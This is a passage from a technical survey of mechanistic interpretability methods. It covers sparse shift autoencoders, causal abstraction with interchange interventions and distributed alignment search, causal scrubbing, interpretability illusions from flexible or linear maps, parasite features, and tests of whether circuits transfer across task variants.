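Heap and colleagues found further support for this by measuring how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. The spread increased in later layers of the trained models, as expected if features were becoming more abstract. It was generally lower in the random models, where many features responded to one or a few tokens.

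Heap and colleagues' result concerns the average description score, which misses the difference in abstractness between features from trained and random models. They don't conclude that sparse autoencoders learn nothing from trained models. Other researchers have found that description scores do distinguish trained from random models when the models have only one layer, and that autoencoders extract much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones.

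A random baseline alone doesn't identify a single explanation, because two incompatible circuits might both do far better than anything in a random network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* acknowledges this and divides the remaining ambiguity into two kinds. The first is underspecification, where many probes or autoencoders can fit the same recorded activations, and the remedy is to restrict which explanations are allowed. The second comes from overdetermination and requires more varied interventions.

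### Data that separate one concept from another

Causal representation learning studies when researchers can recover hidden variables from the data those variables produced. Without extra assumptions, they generally can't, for the same reason that reconstruction error can't distinguish $s, t$ from $u, v$. Joshi and colleagues recommend the field to interpretability researchers because it identifies which assumptions are enough.

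Their main example is the sparse shift autoencoder, from an earlier paper with the same first author, *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2025). It is trained on pairs of texts and rebuilds the difference between the two texts' activations, whereas an ordinary autoencoder rebuilds the activations themselves. For example, one text might describe a pretty pink frame with a matte finish, and the other an ugly grey metallic frame of the same shape. Three concepts differ and two stay the same, but training doesn't require anyone to label them.

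Write $\delta^c$ for the changes in the concepts between two texts and $\delta^z$ for the change in activations. The method rests on four assumptions:

1. The model encodes concepts linearly, so $\delta^z = A\,\delta^c$ for some matrix $A$.
2. Different combinations of concept changes produce different changes in activations. There can't be more varying concepts than activation dimensions.
3. Across all the pairs, the concept changes cover every dimension. No concept always changes in fixed proportion to the others.
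4. For every concept, some pairs leave it fixed, and between them those pairs change all the other concepts. The sizes of the changes also vary continuously.

The fourth assumption can hold even if every pair differs in more than one concept. With three concepts, it holds if some pairs change the first and second, some change the first and third, and some change the second and third.

The proof has two steps. Under the first three assumptions, a perfect reconstruction determines the concept changes up to an invertible remixing, as in the autoencoder example. The researcher then limits the average number of active coordinates to the true average number of concepts that change. Under the fourth assumption, any solution that mixes concepts would exceed this limit, so the only solutions left are the original concepts in some order, each multiplied by a constant. Every column of the decoder is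 then a steering vector that changes only one concept.

Suppose instead that every pair of texts that differs in sentiment also differs in topic, because all the positive texts are film reviews and all the negative ones are restaurant complaints. If sentiment and topic always change in the same proportion, the activations contain only one direction of change, a blend of the two. If the proportions vary, there are two directions, but nearly every way of mixing them has two active coordinates, just like the unmixed concepts, so a limit on active coordinates can't distinguish the concepts from the mixtures. More texts like these won't help, so the researcher needs some pairs that change only the topic and some that change only the sentiment, such as a good and a bad review of the same film.

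Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues depart from the conditions of the proof. The true number of concepts is unknown for real text, so they use a much larger hidden layer. They also limit the total size of the coordinates rather than the number of active ones, which is hard to optimise. They score how well the learned coordinates match known concepts, with 1 being a perfect match, in the final layer of Gemma 2 2B, a Google language model.

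| Data | Sparse shift autoencoder | Best ordinary sparse autoencoder | Probe trained on labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to French | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Two correlated concepts | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| Truthfulness | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| Gender in biographies | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.97 |

The advantage is large when two concepts are correlated but only one changes in each pair, which is the case the theory is designed for. For refusal, the difference is well within the variation between runs, and researchers who have labels can do much better with a probe.

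A method can steer well without having found the right concepts. When Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues enlarged the hidden layer beyond the number of concepts, the match with the true concepts got substantially worse, yet steering became more accurate.

Recovering a concept also doesn't show that the model uses it, since a sparse shift autoencoder, like a probe, learns only from recorded activations. Even the main steering test compares the steered activation with the activation of a target text, without checking what the model writes. In one experiment that did check the output, adding the gender vector at the last layer made the model write more female pronouns. This intervention shows that the final step from activations to words responds to that direction, but not that the model relies on the same direction earlier, when it works out whom a biography is about.

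### Publishing the assumptions

The guarantee for sparse shift autoencoders comes with a list of conditions, so a reader can see where it might fail. Lin and Liu argue that all causal claims in interpretability should have such a list. For activation patching, they name three assumptions: the circuit includes every route the information takes, patching doesn't switch on another route, and the score measures the behaviour in question.

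The evidence comes from the two audits mentioned earlier. In the smaller one, a single coder examined the main text of the ten papers. Six discussed some identification assumptions informally. Five treated a good score on a measure such as faithfulness as if it established the causal claim, and three more did so with caveats. The other two, both critiques of existing methods, distinguished the score from the causal claim.

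In the audit of 30 abstracts, between 19 and 26 papers treated a good score as causal support, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved the coders' disagreements. By the stricter count, these included all six papers on sparse autoencoders but only two of the seven on activation patching. These rates reflect how authors present their papers more than what they considered. The ten papers are better evidence of what authors considered, but Lin and Liu picked them by hand and don't offer them as an estimate for the field.

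They propose that, besides stating in the abstract whether a claim is causal, authors do four things:

1. Name the strategy that is supposed to identify the cause.
2. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the evidence for each.
3. For each core assumption, test it, show how much the results depend on it, or say what finding would count against it.
4. Explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed.

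Lin and Liu apply this to the indirect-object circuit, and complain that Wang and colleagues never addressed the possibility of parallel routes. This is too harsh, since Wang and colleagues discovered the backup name movers. A fairer criticism is that they didn't state that their claim assumes there are no further routes.

The assumptions an author needs to list also depend on the claim. If the claim is only that patching head 9.9 changes the answer on certain prompts, it doesn't matter whether the circuit includes every route. Disclosing assumptions doesn't rule out any rival explanation, and Lin and Liu acknowledge that the new sections could become boilerplate. Disclosure is useful mainly because it shows readers who doubt an assumption which experiment to run. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes the more demanding request that authors who can't single out one explanation report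 the whole class of explanations that remain.

### When several explanations are as good as one

Méloux and colleagues consider the possibility that it doesn't matter if several explanations pass the same tests. Physicists can describe a planet's motion with Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics, which start from different quantities but make the same predictions, and they don't have to decide which is true. Similarly, someone who wants to predict or control a network may accept any explanation that lets them do so. Méloux and colleagues cite a dispute in which critics argued that a method for finding causal directions could work by activating dormant pathways, and so misrepresent the mechanism. The method's defenders answered, in part, that its explanations still predicted the model's behaviour and let people manipulate it.

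This defence works if all the surviving explanations lead to the same answer to every question the user will ask. Some differences between explanations don't affect the answers. For example, if two autoencoders learn the same features in a different order, or with one feature doubled in scale, anyone can convert one into the other without changing anything of substance.

Other differences matter for some purposes but not others. The coordinates $u$ and $v$ work as well as sentiment and topic for compressing activations, but not for changing sentiment alone. Similarly, two circuits may reproduce a network's answers equally well even though only one includes a certain neuron. Either circuit can be used to predict the intact network's answers. But an engineer who wants to delete the neuron needs to know what the network will do without it, and the two circuits may lead to different predictions.

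New inputs raise the same difficulty. In the example of the film reviews and restaurant complaints, a classifier that relies on sentiment and one that relies on topic give the same label to every text in the sample, but different labels to a positive restaurant review. A researcher who has tested only the original texts can't assume that it makes no difference which explanation they choose.

Asking fewer questions leaves more explanations tied for best, but it can also make the ties matter less. A company that only wants to flag negative film reviews doesn't need to separate sentiment from topic, as long as it only handles film reviews. Asking fewer questions doesn't help someone who wants to know which algorithm the network really uses, because they have to choose between the tied explanations.

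Researchers usually stop after finding one explanation, so they don't know what rival explanations would predict. They can look for rivals by repeating the search with different settings or a different random seed. If they find one, they can look for an intervention or input on which the two explanations disagree, and test it. In a network, this often takes little compute. For the second-layer neuron in the XOR circuit, it would take a single run with the two earlier neurons forced to 0 and 1.

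## Testing a proposed algorithm against the network's internals

Suppose a network adds three numbers correctly, and a researcher believes that it adds the first two and then adds the third. Correct answers can't confirm this, because the total is the same in any order. The researcher has to say which activations hold the intermediate sum, change them to represent a different sum, and check whether the network then outputs that new sum plus the third number.

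Causal abstraction is the theory behind this kind of test. The proposed algorithm is a small causal model whose variables people can understand, and a map translates the network's activations into values of those variables. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if corresponding interventions on the two have matching results. Geiger and colleagues compare the approach to cognitive science, which studies the mind at a level between the brain's biochemistry and outward behaviour.

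### Swapping a sum between two inputs

The algorithm has one intermediate variable, $S = x_1 + x_2$, and its answer is $y = S + x_3$. On the base input (1, 2, 3), it gives 6 without any intervention. An interchange intervention computes $S = 9$ on the source input (4, 5, 6) and puts that value into the run on the base input. The third number is still 3, so the answer becomes 12.

The researcher then makes the same swap in the network by taking the activations that supposedly hold $S$ in the source run and patching them into the base run. The network passes if it outputs 12.

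This test can't be used to tell which two numbers' sum was swapped. Each number in the source is 3 more than the corresponding number in the base, so swapping the sum of any two gives 12. With (4, 6, 9) as the source, each pair gives a different result.

| What the copied activations hold | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (4, 6, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing that the network uses | 6 | 6 |
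| The first number | 9 | 9 |
| The sum of the first two | 12 | 13 |
| The sum of the first and third | 12 | 15 |
| The sum of the last two | 12 | 16 |
| The sum of all three | 15 | 19 |

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, write the general requirement as

$$\tau\big(\mathcal{L}_{I \leftarrow i}(x)\big) = \mathcal{H}_{\tau(I \leftarrow i)}\big(\tau(x)\big)$$

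for every input $x$ and every intervention $I \leftarrow i$. Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the network, $\mathcal{H}$ is the algorithm, and $\tau$ is the translation from one to the other. On the left, the researcher intervenes on the network, lets it run and translates the result. On the right, they translate the input and the intervention first and then run the algorithm. Both routes have to end at the same values.

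In their 2025 theory, Geiger and colleagues break such a translation into three operations: dropping some variables, merging several variables into one, and merging values. For the sum, the researcher ignores most neurons, treats the ones that hold $S$ as a single variable, and counts the activations produced by (4, 5) and (2, 7) as the same value, 9.

Networks rarely meet the requirement exactly, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, which is the share of swaps that have the predicted result:

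$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\mathcal{L}_{h \leftarrow h(s_j)}(b_j) = \mathcal{H}_{S \leftarrow S(s_j)}(b_j)\big]$$

where $b_j$ and $s_j$ are the base and source of pair $j$, $h$ stands for the copied activations, and the bracket counts 1 when the two outputs match. The score needs a baseline. On a yes-or-no task, guessing would match the algorithm about half the time. And if a base and its source have the same value of $S$, the algorithm's answer doesn't change, so copying activations that the network ignores would pass.

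### Learning where a variable is

The map need not give each variable its own neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues show why with a small network that computes AND. Its inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 1 for true and 0 for false, and its two hidden neurons are

$$h_1 = x_1\cos 20^\circ - x_2\sin 20^\circ, \qquad h_2 = x_1\sin 20^\circ + x_2\cos 20^\circ$$

The network answers "true" if $h_1 + h_2$ is above 1.8, which is right for all four inputs.

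Suppose a researcher thinks that $h_1$ holds the first input, and tests this with base (0, 1) and source (1, 1). In the algorithm, changing the first input to 1 gives the output "true". In the network, replacing $h_1$ with its value from the source gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the output is "false" and the test fails. But if the researcher first rotates the activations by −20°, the two new coordinates are $x_1$ and $x_2$. Swapping the first coordinate gives (1, 1). Rotating back gives hidden values of 0.60 and 1.28, which add up to 1.88, so the network outputs "true". The algorithm does describe the network, and the first test failed because the researcher looked for the algorithm's variables in single neurons.

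Distributed alignment search, which the same paper introduced, learns the rotation from data:

1. Choose a variable in the algorithm, a place in the network (such as one layer at one token's position), and the number of dimensions $k$ that the variable may occupy there.
2. Start with an arbitrary rotation $R$ of the activations at that place.
3. Run the network on a base and a source, and apply $R$ to both activations.
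4. Copy the first $k$ rotated coordinates from the source to the base, undo the rotation, and let the base run finish.
5. Make the same swap in the algorithm, and take its answer as the label.
6. Adjust $R$ by gradient descent so that the network gives the label a higher probability. The network's own weights stay fixed.
7. Repeat this over many pairs, then measure interchange intervention accuracy on pairs that played no part in the training.

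The search covers one place at a time, so researchers may have to repeat it at many layers and positions. *PLOT* (2026) proposes matching the algorithm's variables to many places jointly. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a version that learns $k$ as well as the rotation.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues tried the method on two tasks. In the first, a small network took four items and predicted whether the first two matched each other if and only if the last two did. In the second, a language model predicted whether one sentence followed from another. The sentences differed by one word, such as "dog" in one and "mammal" in the other. The proposed algorithms, which computed the two equalities in the first task and the relation between the two words in the second, both scored 100%.

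The two perfect scores came from different kinds of representation. In the language model, the subspace that seemed to hold the relation between the words could be split into separate representations of each word, so the model was storing the pair rather than the relation. The equality network's variables couldn't be split this way. Swapping the pair has the same effect on the answer as swapping the relation, so the accuracy score alone didn't show the difference.

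### Replacing everything that should not matter

Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research proposed causal scrubbing in 2022. It also starts from an algorithm and a map. Unlike an interchange intervention, it makes only replacements that should be harmless if the hypothesis is correct, then checks whether the network still performs as well as before.

The hypothesis is that certain activations hold $S$, others hold the third number, and nothing else matters. To test it on the earlier input (1, 2, 3), the researcher replaces the first group with activations from a random input where $S$ is also 3, such as (0, 3, 8). They replace the second group with activations from an input whose third number is also 3, such as (7, 7, 3), and everything else with activations from any input. If the hypothesis is right, the network still outputs 6. The score is how much of the network's performance remains across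 many such random replacements.

Causal scrubbing also scrambles the components that the hypothesis leaves out, which makes it a stricter test of whether they matter than an interchange intervention. During an interchange intervention, the rest of the network runs normally on the base input, so the test can succeed even if the answer also depends on those components. Geiger and colleagues treat causal scrubbing as a form of ablation within their theory.

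Causal scrubbing is much less effective at rejecting hypotheses that are too detailed. Someone could propose that every activation matters and that no two inputs are equivalent. Each activation could then be replaced only with its value on the same input, so the network's performance would not change and the hypothesis would pass perfectly without explaining anything.

### Maps flexible enough to fit any algorithm

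A rotation is a restrictive kind of map. Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires one, and Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens without the restriction. They prove that any algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of any network that meets five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
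2. No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer, so the network never loses information about its input.
3. From every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
4. The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to match the algorithm's variables, with at least one to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

The problem comes mainly from the second assumption, that every input leaves its own distinct activation. The activation then identifies the input, so a sufficiently complicated map can compute the algorithm's variables from it. After a swap, the map can also compute the algorithm's new answer and change the activation to one that makes the network produce that answer. The third assumption guarantees that such an activation exists. A network that had only memorised a table of sums could therefore pass as one that adds in two steps,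 because the map would be doing the adding.

The theorem shows only that a suitable map exists, so Sutter, Minder and colleagues tried to learn such maps. They used distributed alignment search, but replaced the rotation with a reversible neural network. On the equality task, rotations had given much lower accuracy at the third layer of a small network than at the first, which looked like evidence about where the network stored the two equalities. With these more flexible maps, accuracy was almost perfect at every layer. They also reached more than 80% accuracy on a network with random weights.

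The same researchers then tested the indirect-object task on Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Their algorithm had one variable, which recorded whether the names came in the order ABAB or ABBA. Flexible maps fitted this algorithm almost perfectly to untrained models of every size. They also fitted it, less accurately, to the two smallest models after training, although those models never learn the task. The largest model begins to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but the most complicated map had near-perfect accuracy from the first step. The linear map's accuracy rose roughly in line with the model's performance.

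These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network can do the task. But the maps failed to fit one algorithm for the equality task, which copied the first item into a variable and worked out everything else at the end. Its accuracy stayed near 50% with every kind of map, including the flexible ones. Sutter, Minder and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of their maps. In practice, then, a flexible map that someone can train won't fit every algorithm.

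One reply they offer to their own theorem is that the map it describes is an extreme case of overfitting. The map requires perfect information about the network and every input, and nothing guarantees that a map learned from some inputs will work on others. When they trained a map on one set of names and tested it on another, accuracy was low. An ordinary held-out test had missed this problem because its prompts reused names from the training set. The choice of test inputs therefore matters at least as much as their number.

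Another reply is to restrict the maps. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) fixes them in advance, so they can't be overfitted. Most researchers allow only rotations or other linear maps, on the assumption that networks encode concepts linearly. But networks seem to encode some concepts in other ways. Sutter, Minder and colleagues cite evidence that language models represent the days of the week around a circle and numbers along a helix. Researchers may miss such variables if they allow only linear maps, but can find variables that aren't there if they allow any map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues refer to this dilemma in their title, and they see no principled way to choose a compromise.

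If we apply the comparison with random networks described earlier for probes, the most complicated map in the indirect-object experiment gives no information about what the model learned, but the linear map is still informative. Sutter, Minder and colleagues also lean towards the linear map here, though they admit they can't justify the preference formally. They note that even the linear map was sometimes more accurate than the model itself, so it too may have learned part of the task.

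### A patch that opens a dormant pathway

Linear maps can also give misleading results. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) show in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that patching along a single direction can change the output as predicted even when the network doesn't use that direction.

Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is 1 on prompt A and −1 on prompt B, but no later layer uses it. Changing the second would change the answer, but it is 0 on both prompts. Patching the first coordinate from A into B therefore doesn't change the answer, and neither does patching the second, which replaces 0 with 0.

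Now patch along the diagonal, $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. The patched activation is

$$a_B + (p_A - p_B)\,v$$

where $a_B$ is the activation on B, and $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the lengths of the two activations along $v$. These lengths are $1/\sqrt{2}$ and $-1/\sqrt{2}$, so the difference is $\sqrt{2}$ and the result is

$$(-1, 0) + \sqrt{2}\cdot\frac{(1, 1)}{\sqrt{2}} = (0, 1)$$

The patch sets the second coordinate to 1, a value it has on neither prompt, and this changes the answer. Only the first coordinate differs between the prompts. Because the diagonal combines the two, it both differs between the prompts and controls the output, which makes it seem to carry the feature. Makelov and colleagues call the second coordinate dormant because it is inactive until the patch switches it on.

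MLPs are especially prone to this. An MLP's hidden layer typically has many more dimensions than its output, so many directions in the hidden layer have no effect on the output. On the indirect-object task, Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search to find a direction in an MLP that seemed to encode the positions of the names, although Wang and colleagues had found that this MLP contributes very little. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction for the same information in the residual stream, and further experiments on the mechanism supported the residual-stream direction.

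The same algebra may explain why Hase and colleagues found that editing a fact can work in places where the fact doesn't seem to be stored. Makelov and colleagues show that patching along one direction has roughly the same effect as a simple edit to the weights. An edit could therefore insert a new fact through a dormant pathway in a layer that never stored the old one.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that this definition of an illusion is too broad, because intuitive and desirable explanations can also meet it. They attribute the illusions that Makelov and colleagues saw in practice to how that team trained and evaluated its directions. (Atticus Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the 2024 conference version of the paper it criticises.) They argue in part that a network may encode a variable along a direction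 when only part of that direction affects later layers. A patch along the whole direction would then include a part that the network doesn't use, but it would still have found the variable.

The example with two coordinates can be described to favour either side. Let $u$ be the other diagonal, $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$. On each prompt, the activation has equal components along $u$ and $v$, and the second coordinate is their difference divided by $\sqrt{2}$, which is 0. So one could say that $u$ and $v$ both carry the feature and affect the answer, but their effects normally cancel. On this description, $v$ is a genuine part of the mechanism, and the patch merely stops the effects from cancelling.

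Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this alternative but find it implausible. Their results suggest that almost any MLP between two components that communicate a feature will contain a direction like $v$. It would be odd if all those MLPs carried the feature twice and cancelled it out each time. This is a judgement about what networks are likely to do, and successful patches can't settle it, however many there are. Evidence from elsewhere in the network would help, such as whether earlier components write to the direction and later ones read from it.

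### Unrelated directions joined into one variable

The dormant coordinate in that example is one the network doesn't normally use. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* that a map can also join two active directions that are unrelated to each other.

They began with a rule that no competent model of English should follow, in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones ("The woman next to the counter are"). They then searched Pythia 1B for a "gender" variable that would control the verb, using maps only slightly more flexible than rotations, with an extra linear transformation of two coordinates. They found one. Copying the variable from a sentence about a man into one about a woman, or the reverse, shifted the model's preference between "is" and "are" as the rule predicts. The map had connected a direction that separates the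 sentences by gender to another that controls whether the verb is singular or plural. They call such a variable a parasite feature.

That variable is implausible, but the second example came from a published benchmark that presented it as a plausible hypothesis. The proposed algorithm for two-digit addition in Llama 3.1 8B has a variable for whether to carry a one. The sum 27 + 64 = 91 involves a carry and 18 + 11 = 29 doesn't, so copying the variable from the second sum into the first should give 81. Rotations can't find such a variable in this model, but the slightly more flexible map could, and the swaps worked as predicted.

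Sutter, Yao and colleagues then deleted the two dimensions the map had found. Accuracy at addition fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting two random dimensions left it at about 99.1%. Although swapping the supposed carry could change the answer, the model hardly needed those dimensions to add. They acknowledge that other components may have compensated. A second reason for doubt is that they could use the same kind of map and the carry direction to change the answer by amounts other than 10, which no rule for carrying would do.

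They also prove that a suitable linear map exists under fairly mild conditions. One direction must separate the inputs into two tight groups, another must steer the output, and the inputs must not lie too close to the point where the output switches. A similar theorem holds for rotations, under stricter conditions. Allowing only linear maps therefore makes false discoveries less likely but doesn't rule them out.

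Their diagnostic is to move the activation to many different points in the two dimensions and record the output at each. They tried this on subject number, a variable the model should have. The activations for singular and plural subjects already lay in the regions that produce the matching verb forms. With the parasites, the activations for both groups of inputs lay in a region where the output hardly changed, and the regions that did change it lay in a different direction. Finding a parasite doesn't prove that the hypothesis is wrong, because Llama may well compute a carry and represent it in a way that linear maps can't find.

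### Two inputs that are always equal

Even a simple map with a perfect score can get a mechanism wrong if the test inputs are too alike. The LessWrong post *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* gives an example small enough to check by hand.

A model has two inputs, $X_1$ and $X_2$. An internal variable $X_3$ copies $X_1$, and the output $X_5$ copies $X_3$, so $X_2$ has no effect on the output. We test the model only on the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1). The proposed algorithm is a chain in which $Y_2$ copies $Y_1$ and the output $Y_3$ copies $Y_2$. The map correctly matches $Y_2$ to $X_3$ and $Y_3$ to $X_5$, but it wrongly matches $Y_1$ to $X_2$ instead of $X_1$.

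| Input $(X_1, X_2)$ | Intervention on $X_3$ and $Y_2$ | Model's output | Algorithm's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | None | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 0) | Set to 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 0) | Set to 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | None | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | Set to 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | Set to 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0), not in the test set | None | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 1), not in the test set | None | 0 | 1 |

The algorithm passes all six possible tests and is a valid abstraction on these inputs, although it implies that $X_2$ causes the output. It makes the wrong prediction on both other inputs.

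A commenter under the post replies that causal models always depend on assumptions about the inputs. For any model, any abstraction of it and any set of inputs, someone can construct a second model that behaves identically on that set but differently on one further input, where the abstraction fails. No test on the original set could tell the two models apart, so the commenter considers it unreasonable to blame causal abstraction for not doing so. Some definitions make the dependence on inputs explicit. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), for instance, defines an algorithm as an abstraction of a network relative to a particular dataset of input pairs.

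The post's author agrees about the inputs but mainly objects that the abstraction misdescribes how the model works even on (0, 0) and (1, 1), where all the abstraction's predictions are right. The wrong prediction on (1, 0) is a symptom of that. Another commenter suggests attaching the condition $x_1 = x_2$ to the explanation, since an account of typical behaviour can be useful even if it has exceptions. The author answers that the condition would make the predictions correct without making the explanation a good one.

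Both sides are partly right, because they want different things from an abstraction. With the condition attached, the algorithm reliably summarizes what the model does on equal inputs. But it doesn't identify which input the output depends on, and a claim about mechanism has to do that. The tests didn't reveal the mistake because none of them intervened on $Y_1$. Setting $Y_1$ to 1 on the input (0, 0) would mean setting $X_2$ to 1, after which the model would output 0 and the algorithm 1. This intervention creates the input (0, 1), so restricting the tests to equal inputs also rules out the one experiment that would expose the error.

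A language model may follow such a rule even though no one chose it. In the earlier example of film reviews and restaurant complaints, sentiment corresponds to $X_1$ and topic to $X_2$. A researcher could run thousands of swaps on these texts and still attribute the model's answers to the wrong variable.

### Who chooses the variables

All these tests start with variables that somebody chose, so the earlier objection that such choices are subjective applies to them too. Epidemiologists have had the same debate. Hernán (2016) argued that asking whether obesity causes death makes sense only after specifying how people's weight would change, because different ways of changing it correspond to different causal questions.

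For the three-number sum the objection hardly matters, since everyone will compute the same $S$. It matters much more for an algorithm such as "refuse if the request is harmful". Two researchers who label different requests as harmful are testing two different algorithms, and both algorithms might get high scores on the same network. Methods that find features without labels still have this problem, because someone has to choose the training texts and decide what a good feature looks like, for example that it should rarely be active.

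One proposal is to take the variables, and the limits on the maps, from an established theory of the subject. The position paper *Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability* argues that researchers who study language should use linguistics in this way. It says that the possible maps are essentially unconstrained at present, which makes results hard to reproduce or generalise, and that linguistic theory would supply explicit restrictions that an experiment could falsify. Its case studies come from phonology (the sound patterns of languages) and morphology (the structure of words).

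This would have prevented the first parasite, because no rule of English makes a verb's number depend on its subject's gender, and a researcher who followed the grammar would never have trained that map. It would not have prevented the second, because carrying a one is a standard step in adding two-digit numbers by hand, and a researcher guided by arithmetic would have proposed that same variable. The deletion test, which relied on the network rather than on a theory of addition, raised doubts about it.

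## Testing whether a circuit found on some inputs holds on others

Researchers usually find a circuit using prompts from a few templates, then name it after a whole task, such as addition. Relying on the circuit more broadly requires knowing whether the measured effects hold on other prompts. Joshi and colleagues treat this as a question of causal transportability, a theory that Pearl and Elias Bareinboim developed to determine when an experimental result from one population applies to another. For example, the theory can be used to determine whether the results of a drug trial in one city apply to patients in another.

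### Reweighting the effects

In the simplest case, inputs fall into types, and the average effect of an intervention within each type is the same in both populations. The average effect in the new population is then

$$\text{effect}^* = \sum_z \text{effect}(z)\,p^*(z)$$

where $z$ is a type of input, $\text{effect}(z)$ is the average effect measured on inputs of that type, and $p^*(z)$ is that type's share of the new population.

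Suppose that ablating a head lowers the logit difference by 2.0 on template A and by 0.5 on template B. If 90% of the test prompts follow template A and the rest follow template B, the average effect is 0.9 × 2.0 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 1.85. If only 20% of users' prompts follow template A and the rest follow template B, the average effect is 0.2 × 2.0 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.8. The average falls by more than half, although the head's effect on each template is unchanged. A researcher who expected 1.85 on users' prompts would be wrong only because they didn't reweight the two effects to match the users' mix of templates.

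Now suppose that 20% of users' prompts follow template A, 50% follow B, and 30% follow a template C that nobody has tested. The tested templates contribute 0.4 + 0.25 = 0.65, so the average effect is $0.65 + 0.3c$, where $c$ is the effect on template C. The average would be 1.25 if $c$ were 2.0, and 0.05 if $c$ were −2.0. Testing more prompts from A and B won't narrow this range. The formula assumes that every type in the new population also occurs in the old one, which template C violates. In the earlier example where two inputs were always equal, unequal inputs were an untested type.

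The other assumption is that the effect is stable within a type. Suppose the effect on template A is 3.0 with common names and 1.0 with rare ones, and the test prompts contained equal numbers of each. The researcher measures 2.0, but the average effect will be closer to 1.0 for users who mostly write rare names. The prediction is wrong even though every template was tested, because the researcher's types were too broad to separate common names from rare ones.

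Unlike retesting a patient, rerunning a prompt with the same ablation always gives the same result. The effect would therefore be perfectly stable within each type if every type contained a single prompt, but then almost every new prompt would belong to an untested type. Narrowing the types makes the effect more likely to be stable within each one but makes the types less likely to cover new prompts, so the researcher has to find a division with good enough stability and coverage.

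A faithfulness score is the circuit's response divided by the full model's, so to predict the score on a new mixture of templates, a researcher has to reweight the two responses separately before dividing. Suppose the full model's response is 4 on template A and 1 on template B, while the circuit alone gives 3.6 and 0.2. The circuit's faithfulness is then 90% on A and 20% on B. On an equal mixture it is (3.6 + 0.2)/(4 + 1), or 76%, whereas averaging the two percentages would give 55%.

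### Thirty-two versions of four tasks

The best test so far of whether circuits hold across versions of a task comes from Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*. They used four tasks:

- indirect object identification
- entity binding, where the prompt lists which object is in which box and the model has to name the object in one of them
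- addition
- sequence completion, where the model continues a repeated list of names

They wrote 32 variants of these tasks, which differ in complexity (such as the number of boxes), syntax (such as word order) or domain (such as names or letters). They used GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They compared only variants that differed in one respect, and only in a model that did the task reasonably well, which left 136 pairs.

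For each variant, Rai and colleagues searched for a circuit on 600 prompts and tested it on 200 others. They used EAP-IG, an automated method that estimates from gradients how much each connection between components (an "edge") matters to the output. The circuit consists of the top 5% of edges. During a test, all other edges carry values from a paired prompt. The score is

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(G) - m(\varnothing)}$$

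where $m$ is the logit difference, $G$ is the full model, $C$ is the circuit, and $\varnothing$ is the model with every edge set from the paired prompt. A circuit that matches the full model scores 1, and a circuit that recovers nothing scores 0. Scores can fall outside this range.

To decide whether a circuit found on variant $i$ transfers to variant $j$, Rai and colleagues compare it with the circuit found on $j$ itself, using $j$'s test prompts for both. The transfer fails if

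$$f(C_j, D_j) - f(C_i, D_j) > \max(\epsilon_i, \epsilon_j)$$

where $D_j$ is the test set and $\epsilon$ is a noise floor. They estimate the floor for each variant by drawing two random resamples of its test prompts, scoring the variant's own circuit on both, and repeating this 2,000 times. The floor is a gap that only 5% of these repeats exceeded. Its median was 5.6 percentage points.

| Task | Transfers both ways | Transfers one way | Transfers neither way |
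|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition (Llama only) | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Fewer than a third of the 136 pairs transferred in both directions. Entity binding accounts for 101 of them, so the totals mostly reflect that task. Among the other 35 pairs, 15 transferred in both directions, 16 in one and 4 in neither.

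Rai and colleagues treat the seven pairs that failed in both directions as their strongest evidence that a model handles two versions of a task differently. Three of the seven are the same pair tested in each of the three models, comparing prompts that use names like "Mary" with prompts that use labels like "Person X". A fourth, in Llama, compares indirect-object prompts that have three names with prompts that have an extra sentence in the middle. The remaining three are entity-binding pairs, which compare questions about the eighth item in a list with questions about the first item (in Llama) or the third or fourth (in Qwen).

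### What counts as a failed transfer

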